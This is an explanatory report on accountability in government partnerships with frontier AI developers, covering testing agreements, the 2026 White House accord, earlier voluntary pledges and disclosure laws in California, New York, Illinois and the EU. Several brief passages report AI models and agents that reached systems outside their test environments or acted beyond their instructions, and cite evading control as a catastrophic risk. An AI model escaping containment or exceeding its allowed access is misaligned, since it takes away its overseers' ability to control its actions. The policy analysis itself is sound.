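# Accountability in partnerships between governments and frontier AI developers

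## What these partnerships are and what accountability means

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Only a few companies do this. Governments now test their new models before public release, buy models for their own departments, help protect models from theft, and sometimes hold back a release. A partnership here means any continuing arrangement in which a government and a frontier developer exchange access, money, information or protection. The company is accountable for how it handles a powerful technology, and the government for how well it oversees a company from which it also wants things.

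Three public bodies matter most. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department, and tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it became CAISI (NIST, 2025). By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". Its agreements with developers mostly use the name CAISI, which remains more convenient. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government that also tests models before release. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It is the only regulator of the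 three, and makers can be fined under the Act if they don't comply with its requests for information.

### What each side gives and gets

In a voluntary pledge, a company publicly promises to behave in a certain way. The government lends the promise some prestige and may hold off legislating. Six companies made such pledges in the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which covers controls, audits and board oversight.

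Under testing agreements, developers give government testers their models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. In return, developers get feedback from specialists across government, some of whom can test in classified settings. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements", which leaves the company to decide what to do about a bad result.

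A research agreement is a similar kind of partnership. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, has had one with the center since February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the first product, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale had the capacity to build the test, while the government chose chemistry as the subject and contributed its knowledge of the risks.

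Procurement is more familiar. The government pays, and the company supplies a model or a service built on one. Procurement can also involve testing. NIST reports that CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of federal agencies, to support the evaluation of AI at the point of purchase. A single relationship can fall into more than one category. Google DeepMind's *Working with governments worldwide to benefit people through frontier AI* lists, for Britain alone, a jointly developed tool to speed up planning decisions and a research partnership with UK AISI, the body that tests the company's models.

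In shared security work, the company reports attacks and accidents, and the government shares what its agencies know about threats. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions during training or testing. The ninth is to notify the government. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) goes further and proposes developing secure computing infrastructure in partnership with the US Department of Energy and its national laboratories.

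Joint development, in which the state helps build the frontier model, is the closest kind of partnership. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a version in which the United States and its allies would invest together in a training cluster.

Hardly any of this resembles what economists and finance ministries usually call a public-private partnership. The World Bank's *What is a PPP* defines the term as a long-term contract for a public asset or service, in which the private party bears significant risk and its pay depends on performance. Most such contracts run for 20 to 30 years. For example, a company might finance, build and maintain a hospital, and the government would pay only while the building met an agreed standard. The contract specifies outputs, and serious, lasting failure should end it. Much of the accountability therefore comes from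 the contract itself, because both parties know what the company owes and what it loses if it falls short. A testing agreement can't set a comparable standard, because neither party can write down in advance what a safe enough model looks like. The risk of a dangerous model also falls largely on people outside the agreement.

### A narrow meaning of accountability

People use the word "accountability" loosely, for almost anything they want more of in public life. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines it narrowly so that an investigator could establish whether an arrangement includes it. He calls it "a relationship between an actor and a forum" in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a regulator,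 a court, a parliament or a journalist. Bovens had European public bodies in mind, but the actor can equally be a company.

Scholars have disagreed about whether accountability requires the possibility of a sanction. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who include a possible sanction in the definition, since without it the actor is only supplying information and can stop when it likes. The sanction need not be imposed, and it need not be formal. Bovens counts ruinous publicity and the work of ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but often secure redress. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test to AI companies. It calls for a named person on the record of every consequential decision, but concedes that a record alone yields only answerability and that naming someone serves no real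 purpose if the record can change nothing.

This definition distinguishes accountability from transparency, responsibility and liability. Transparency means that information is available, but a developer can publish a 200-page safety report and still owe no one an answer to a follow-up question. Responsibility concerns whose job something was. Bovens (2007), in *New Forms of Accountability and EU-Governance*, notes that Dutch distinguishes responsibility (*verantwoordelijkheid*) from accountability (*verantwoording*), both from the verb for "to answer". The head of safety at a company can be responsible for a test without ever having to defend it before an outsider. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or repair it. It can be one of the consequences in an accountability relationship, but it can also arise without much explanation, as when a company settles a lawsuit without disclosing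 its files.

Control is wider than accountability because it includes orders given beforehand. A rule that a company may not sell a model until a government approves it is control. It is also accountability if the company has to justify itself to get that approval.

Accountability in any partnership raises four questions: who must answer, to whom, for what, and with what consequences. The first is hard because of what Bovens calls "the problem of many hands", in which so many people have contributed to a decision that no one seems responsible for it, and a forum must choose whether to pursue the organisation, its chief or the individuals. The second is complicated by "the problem of many eyes", since a developer may face a regulator, a court, a legislative committee and the press at once, each with its own idea of good conduct. Bovens's own list replaces the question about consequences with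 one about why the actor must answer. The reason may be a hierarchy, a contract or a voluntary undertaking, and with AI developers it shapes the answers to all the other questions.

### One withheld test result

Suppose a developer lets government testers try a new model a month before release. The company's own staff have already found that in one trial out of ten, the model gave real help with planning a serious cyberattack. The company leaves this result out of the file it sends to the testers. They do not find the behaviour themselves, and the model goes on sale. Some months later, an employee tells a newspaper about the omitted result.

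| | Duty rests on a pledge | Duty rests on a contract | Duty rests on a statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers? | The company, in general terms | The company that signed | Any company the law covers, and perhaps an officer who certified the file |
| To whom? | The public and the press, who cannot compel a reply | The agency that signed, then a court if the two fall out | A regulator, then a court |
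| For what? | A promise in the company's own words | The results that the clause lists | The results that the law defines |
| With what consequence? | Bad publicity and a cooler relationship | Loss of the contract or of payment, perhaps damages | A fine, or an order to disclose and repair |

The company can reply that it pledged to share "significant" findings and did not think this one was significant. Nobody has the authority under the pledge to decide whether it was. A consumer-protection agency might treat the broken promise as deception, but its power to do so would come from a statute, not the pledge.

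The contract looks firmer, but how firm it is depends on the government's leverage. An agency that is buying the model can stop paying. If it is only testing the model, it can end the agreement, but it would then lose early access to the next model, which hurts the agency at least as much as the company. Outsiders may also be unable to tell what the company agreed to. Haven's *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (2024) points out that when the US institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, the full text stayed private and the press release included no consequence for a company that disregarded the results. Similarly, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September.

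A statute gives the clearest answers and also binds developers that would never have signed an agreement. In this story, though, the regulator could not have enforced the statute until the employee spoke, because it did not know that the result existed. A legal duty to disclose is much more effective when somebody outside the company can discover a breach.

If the testers had known about the result and kept quiet to protect a useful relationship, the agency should also have to explain its own conduct to the legislature, an official auditor or a court. The company's pledge or contract would not make the agency answerable to any of them, because each is only between the company and the agency.

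### Why overseers struggle

The withheld result is an example of information asymmetry, in which one party knows much more than the other. The problem is acute in frontier AI. To judge a developer's safety claims, an outsider needs continuing access to unpublished details of the model, internal processes and proprietary data, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that most governments have trouble building and keeping the expertise to use such access. Money is part of the trouble. CAISI receives $10 million a year. By its own account, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has £66 million, more than 100 technical staff and priority use of public supercomputers. It still sees only what companies agree to show it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of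 statutory powers to obtain access to models and the lack of independent verification of safety claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes the second point more strongly, saying that safety claims "still rely entirely" on tests that the companies run themselves or on assessors that they choose.

Governments also depend on the companies they oversee. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that a government may need a developer for its own operations and, in some cases, for investment and tax revenue. A ministry that relies on a company's model will hesitate to order the company to withdraw it.

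The small number of developers makes accountability harder. As of May 2026, CAISI had testing agreements with five American developers: Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. It had renegotiated earlier agreements with the last two, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. A city can usually replace a road contractor that misbehaves, but a testing body that falls out with one of five developers loses sight of a large part of the frontier, and the developer knows it. In Britain, UK AISI relies on companies' goodwill because it cannot compel them to share models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute's access has been under threat, even though it judges the institute's first three years highly effective.

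An overseer in this position is open to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of this idea in 1971. Capture can happen without bribery, since officials may depend on companies for information, hope to work for them later, or come to see problems as the industry does. The usual warning sign is staff moving between the industry and the agency, but this is hard to interpret in AI. UK AISI's vice-chair once led the governance team at OpenAI, and one of its research directors came from Google DeepMind. Such hires narrow the information gap by helping the institute understand the models, but they also bring it closer to the companies.

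A government can favor industry without being captured by it. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the center's tasks both evaluating dangerous capabilities and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This is an openly stated policy of promoting industry, and voters can hold an administration to account for it.

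An Associated Press (AP) investigation, carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), is harder to assess. Two former officials said anonymously that the White House had recently asked the center to report to it informally. Critics told the AP that the center might now alter or mute its findings in deference to the tech industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring it prominence and money. The report documents no case of a finding being changed, and reporting to the White House is mainly a matter of political control, which may or may not favour the companies. The report does establish that the center has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Congress began asking in August why the test reports had stopped. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the center.

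## Voluntary pledges and how well companies keep them

A voluntary pledge is the easiest kind of partnership to set up, because officials and executives can agree on one in days without a legislature. A company can abandon a pledge almost as easily, so the pledge's value depends on what else holds the company to it.

### What makes a company keep a promise

Reputation gives companies one reason to keep their pledges. Customers, investors and officials may trust a company less after it breaks a public promise, but only if they can tell that it has. Anyone can notice when a company releases a new model without the safety report it promised to publish, but a company that promises strong security can fall short for years before an outsider finds out.

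A company will more readily accept an extra month of testing if its rivals do too, which is one reason governments collect signatures in groups. But once one developer skips the extra testing, the others lose business by waiting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that even well-intentioned companies may struggle to comply with voluntary measures that need coordinated action.

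Employees often know about a broken promise first, and they can object, resign or talk to a journalist. But this can prevent harm only if executives listen. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, this happened months before Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was hacked, and OpenAI now faces a lawsuit over the hack.

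Finally, a company may keep a pledge to persuade legislators that they don't need to pass a law, but only if it believes they might pass one. In the United States, the threat of legislation has been weak. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president, at the launch of the White House accord, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. President Trump also opposes federal legislation on AI safety. The threat may grow in 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress.

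### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a short document, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the signatories agreed on the text.

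The companies had a large part in writing the pledge. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a state dinner for the Chinese president the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg then circulated a draft before the lunch and Huang gathered support. Administration officials also helped shape the text.

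Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments:

1. The company runs internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
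2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and ensures that the company acts on them.

The language about hacking was included because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside a test environment.

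Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, "almost like a constitution". Safety advocates replied that a moral bond is different from an enforceable one, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). The accord's text is more modest than Trump's description. It makes each company responsible for safety and allows that lawmakers may eventually want to codify the measures.

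The September text contained no dates. The companies agreed to some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement.

| Commitment | What the companies agreed in December | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 | How strict the standards must be |
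| Internal team | Form one by 31 December 2026 | Whether it can delay a release |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | When the auditor must finish, and who outside the company sees the result |
| Board committee | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | What follows if the committee finds a breach |

The accord has no penalty and no named enforcer. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the new deadlines "binding" but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. The board review is also worded more softly than the rest. The companies "will aim" to have the committee meet, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

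The board committee comes closest to a forum in Bovens's sense, because it can question managers and judge what they have done, but it is part of the company. None of the four commitments requires a company to show its auditor's findings to the government or the public. If an auditor reported that a company's controls didn't work and the company released its next model anyway, the company would arguably have broken its promise to fix problems, but outsiders might never learn of it.

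### The Super Intelligence Force

The December dates came out of a meeting between the companies and the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director; and Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

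The Super Intelligence Force coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. It answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff. It had no statutory authority or budget when Trump named its leaders (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It can ask a company for an explanation but cannot require one.

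The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to advise on how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The 120 days end in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the companies' boards are due to review compliance. The Force would therefore have little time to use the boards' findings, even if the companies shared them.

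Ferguson has more power in his other job at the FTC. The agency is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, over AI agents that escaped their test environments. So two of the six signatories are discussing a voluntary accord with a body whose vice chair is also investigating them. This may make them take the accord more seriously, but it also gives them a reason to be careful about what they volunteer.

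### What happened to the 2023 commitments

It is too early to know whether companies will keep the accord. There is better evidence on the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration secured in 2023. Seven companies signed in July of that year, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. They made eight commitments:

- test their models for dangerous capabilities, including with outside testers
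- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that would let a thief run it
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people to identify AI-generated content
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do
- research risks to society
- use AI to address major social problems.

Wang and colleagues turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two team members independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the full team settled the rest.

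The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper gives 22.9% in one place, but only the lower figure fits its account of the individual scores.) They did next worst on rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws, at 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored any points for sharing information with the government, through their testing agreements of August 2024. Every company reported on what its models could do, which also helps sell the models.

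These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Except for the commitment to report publicly, the companies had not promised to publish anything, and they have good reasons to keep some security details secret, so some of the low scores may be unfair. Wang and colleagues think most companies could disclose more without helping thieves, because for every security indicator at least one company had published enough to pass.

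Other scores were generous. Companies averaged 92% on identifying AI-generated content, but many passed automatically because they make no audio or image models. Meta earned the point on protecting children for its work with two child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse material.

It is also hard to tell whether the commitments changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to what the White House wanted. If so, a high score may only show that a company promised to do what it was doing anyway.

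They blame part of the poor record on the design of the White House commitments, which included no monitoring system. They recommend that future pledges be precise, fit each company's business, and allow the public to check the results. The 2026 accord improves on checking by requiring an outside auditor, although the public may never see the audit. It is no more precise, since "robust internal controls" leaves about as much room for argument as anything in the 2023 text.

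### The Seoul commitments and the promise to stop

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it identifies and reduces severe risks and setting thresholds beyond which a risk becomes intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

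The easiest part of the pledge to check was whether signatories had published a framework. As of November 2025, eight of the twenty had not, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

The twelve published frameworks also differ in how much of the promise to stop they cover. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts nine with conditions for halting a release and eight with conditions for halting development. Only six have both: Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's, Meta's, Microsoft's and that of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. Eighteen months after Seoul, fewer than a third of the signatories had a published policy covering both release and development.

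Pledges also differ in how firmly they are worded. Meta's framework says that if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk, "we will stop development". xAI's framework describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", a commitment that would be hard to break. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) gave all twelve frameworks low scores against 65 criteria. They suggest this may be natural in such a young field, but they also found many commitments too vague for outsiders to judge whether companies had kept them. Outside reviews of compliance would help, and *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reports that Anthropic and G42 had committed to commission them.

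A pledge to pause development constrains a company only once it has a reason to pause. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause whether or not its competitors did. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The argument has some merit, since a pause by one company doesn't stop others from building a dangerous model. But that was also true when Anthropic first made the commitment in 2023, although it could still hope then that competitors and governments would adopt similar rules.

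Critics saw the change as evidence that the company would put the AI race ahead of its principles. In November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so it is unclear how many objected to this change.

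Anthropic did at least change its policy openly. A company that quietly ignored an impressive written promise would attract less criticism and be less accountable. Still, a developer can withdraw a voluntary commitment when it starts to matter, and outsiders can only complain.

### Britain and the Dumfries House Principles

Business Quarter reported in December 2026 that British Prime Minister Andy Burnham had also indicated that international principles should come before a national AI bill. A parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September. In a speech on 30 November, Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

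This order makes some sense for a country whose main AI suppliers are mostly foreign. An international agreement could reach companies that might otherwise delay or withhold products from Britain to avoid a national law. In the meantime, UK AISI has to keep relying on companies' goodwill for access to their models.

King Charles brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts policy discussions, ran the confidential talks that followed. The ten Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December, call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design", caution at the frontier, and fair sharing of benefits and burdens. They also call for humans to remain in control and keep responsibility for the decisions with the greatest consequences, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set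 out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

It is not clear that the Dumfries House Principles bind anyone. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists those companies and Amazon only among the participants who helped develop the text, and says the principles do not aim "to prescribe a regulatory system". The principles contain no deadlines comparable to the American ones.

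Microsoft and Amazon, which declined to sign the White House accord, took part in this process. They may have preferred its approach, but it also required less of them, which made it easier to support. The principles do not set out how they should be applied. In the same announcement, John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said that engineers now had to turn them into practice, which includes being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

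### Are pledges worth having?

Supporters of pledges can point out how quickly they are made: the White House accord went from a dinner conversation to a signed document in about a week, while Congress has been deadlocked on AI for much longer. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation, although it leaves some questions unanswered.

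Pledges are also flexible. Wang and colleagues, who are critical of them, accept that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and pursue goals other than minimising legal risk. Laws can go out of date. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September that technological change was one reason the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI had been "rendered obsolete".

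The best argument for pledges is that legislators can learn from them. Safety frameworks began as a voluntary practice in 2023 and became an international commitment in 2024. California law now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow one. Legislators would have found it much harder to design that requirement if companies hadn't already tried several versions of these frameworks.

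One argument against pledges is that companies tend not to keep the most burdensome ones. The 2023 scores fit this pattern. Companies did well on publicising their models' capabilities and badly on security and sharing information with the government, although secrecy explains part of the gap. Anthropic's decision fits better, because the company itself gave competition as the reason. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks. Pledges can also make legislation seem less urgent. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing.

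On this evidence, pledges are useful for trying out rules but a poor substitute for them. They only work as trials if someone records the results. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after making a pledge, companies publish a report on what they did to meet each commitment. For the White House accord, this would mean a public report from each company by the end of March 2027, which neither the four commitments nor the December deadlines require.

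## Disclosure required by law

A company that knows its product is good, and can prove it for free, has an incentive to say so even if no law requires it. Economists have modeled how much disclosure this incentive produces, which helps show what a legal duty can add to voluntary publication.

### Why some companies stay silent

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that nearly every company would disclose its quality if its claims were verifiable and free to make. Suppose each company's quality is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Buyers can't observe quality, but they can check whatever a company tells them, and they pay what they expect the product to be worth. If all the companies stayed silent, buyers would pay 0.5, the average. Every company above 0.5 would then earn more by disclosing. Once they did, the silent companies would average 0.25,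 and those above 0.25 would have a reason to disclose too. This continues until only the worst companies have nothing to gain by disclosing, and buyers assume that any silent company is one of them.

In 1982, Boyan Jovanovic added a cost of disclosure to the model, which leads some companies to stay silent. A company of quality q earns q − c if it discloses, where c is the cost. If every company below quality t stays silent, buyers pay each of them t/2, the average quality of the silent group. A company at t earns the same either way, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c. With a cost of 0.2, the lowest 40% of companies stay silent and buyers pay them 0.2 each. A company of quality 0.3 would earn only 0.1 by disclosing, so it stays silent even though buyers undervalue it. If the cost reaches 0.5, no company discloses.

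In this model, forcing the silent 40% to disclose would not obviously help anyone. Buyers already pay the right price for the group on average. A law would move money from its worse members to its better ones, and each would have to spend 0.2 to disclose. So silence alone can't justify a legal duty. For AI safety, the case for one is that several of the model's assumptions don't hold.

Required disclosure depends most on buyers being able to check a developer's claims. To check a claim that a model gives no real help to someone building a biological weapon, a buyer needs access to the model, the tests and perhaps classified knowledge. Without such checks, a careless developer can publish the same reassuring claim as a careful one.

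Customers may not care, either, whether a developer discloses catastrophic risks. A business that subscribes to a coding model wants the code to work, and the harm from a large cyberattack would fall mostly on people who aren't the developer's customers. The business therefore has little reason to pay less when the developer is silent about such risks.

The model also assumes that everyone knows the company has the information. A developer that never ran a test has nothing to disclose, and outsiders can't distinguish it from one hiding a bad result, so developers have a good reason not to run the test.

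Safety also has many dimensions, so a developer can publish its good results and leave out the rest. The drawbacks of disclosure tend to be greatest when the information is most sensitive. Consistent with this, companies that made the 2023 White House commitments published far more about what their models could do than about how they protected model weights.

A statute can fix part of the problem by penalising false claims and requiring every developer to report under the same headings. It can also give the information to regulators and journalists who care about strangers, even though it can't make customers care about them.

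### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, came into force on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) states in its findings that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

The law applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must do four things:

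1. Publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using its own models internally. It must review the framework every year.
2. Publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part.
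3. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.
4. Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

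"Catastrophic risk" here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A model that slowly worsened the advice given to millions of patients would fall outside the definition.

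The law leaves the substance of the framework to the company. An analysis for the California Assembly said the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The statute requires a developer to describe only how it "approaches" national and international standards and independent assessments, so a company could apparently comply by writing that it uses no outside assessors. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* overstates the duty when it describes the frameworks as having to show alignment with those standards and include independent assessments.

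The law does add a duty to follow the framework, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable until the company removes it from the document. A developer that wanted to drop a commitment to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, would have to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it would not need anyone's permission.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, an amendment that replaced its text, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Much of the amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats SB 53 word for word, but a few changes make it stricter. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer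 "handles" each subject. A new office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to any alternative schedule for the confidential summaries, whereas in California the developer only has to notify the state. Large developers must also file a statement with the office that names their contacts and main owners, including anyone who owns 5% or more of a privately held company. They may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement.

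Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the act takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor begin a year later. The three states now use the same thresholds, although Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe New York's law as having a higher casualty threshold and a separate test based on computing costs. The amended RAISE Act has neither. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* passed by the state senate also calls for the risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make it easier to compare developers.

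The European Union regulates more models and more kinds of risk than the three state laws do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the lower threshold of the EU's AI Act at 10²³ operations. A developer whose model exceeds it must produce technical documentation and a copyright policy. If the model exceeds 10²⁵ operations or the EU AI Office designates it, the developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. These risks include large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, which none of the state laws cover.

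Much of this information goes to officials instead of the public. Developers keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, give some of it to companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of their training data. A voluntary Code of Practice adds detail to the Act's broadly worded duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office their framework and a report on each model, but they need to publish summaries only to the extent that this helps assess or reduce the risks. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, so it has to demonstrate compliance another way.

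| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | August 2025 for new models |
| Who owes the full duties | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the AI Office designates |
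| What the public sees | Framework; a report on each model | Same, with a more detailed framework | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data; summaries of the framework and model reports where needed |
| What officials receive | Confidential summaries of internal-use risks; incident reports | Same, plus details of ownership | Same as California, plus company contacts and the redacted audit report | Framework and model reports; technical documentation on request; incident reports |
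| What a company may withhold from publication | Trade secrets; details that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security; anything another law protects | Same | Same | Sensitive commercial information; details that would weaken safeguards |

Outsiders can't easily tell which models these laws cover. According to CSIS, the research organisation Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026, all from xAI or OpenAI, and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. CSIS concludes that the state thresholds would in practice reach just those two developers. This is probably an undercount, because developers rarely publish how much computing they used and Epoch has to estimate it. A law meant to inform the public shouldn't depend on a number that the public can't see. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend updates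 to the definitions each year and to consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered.

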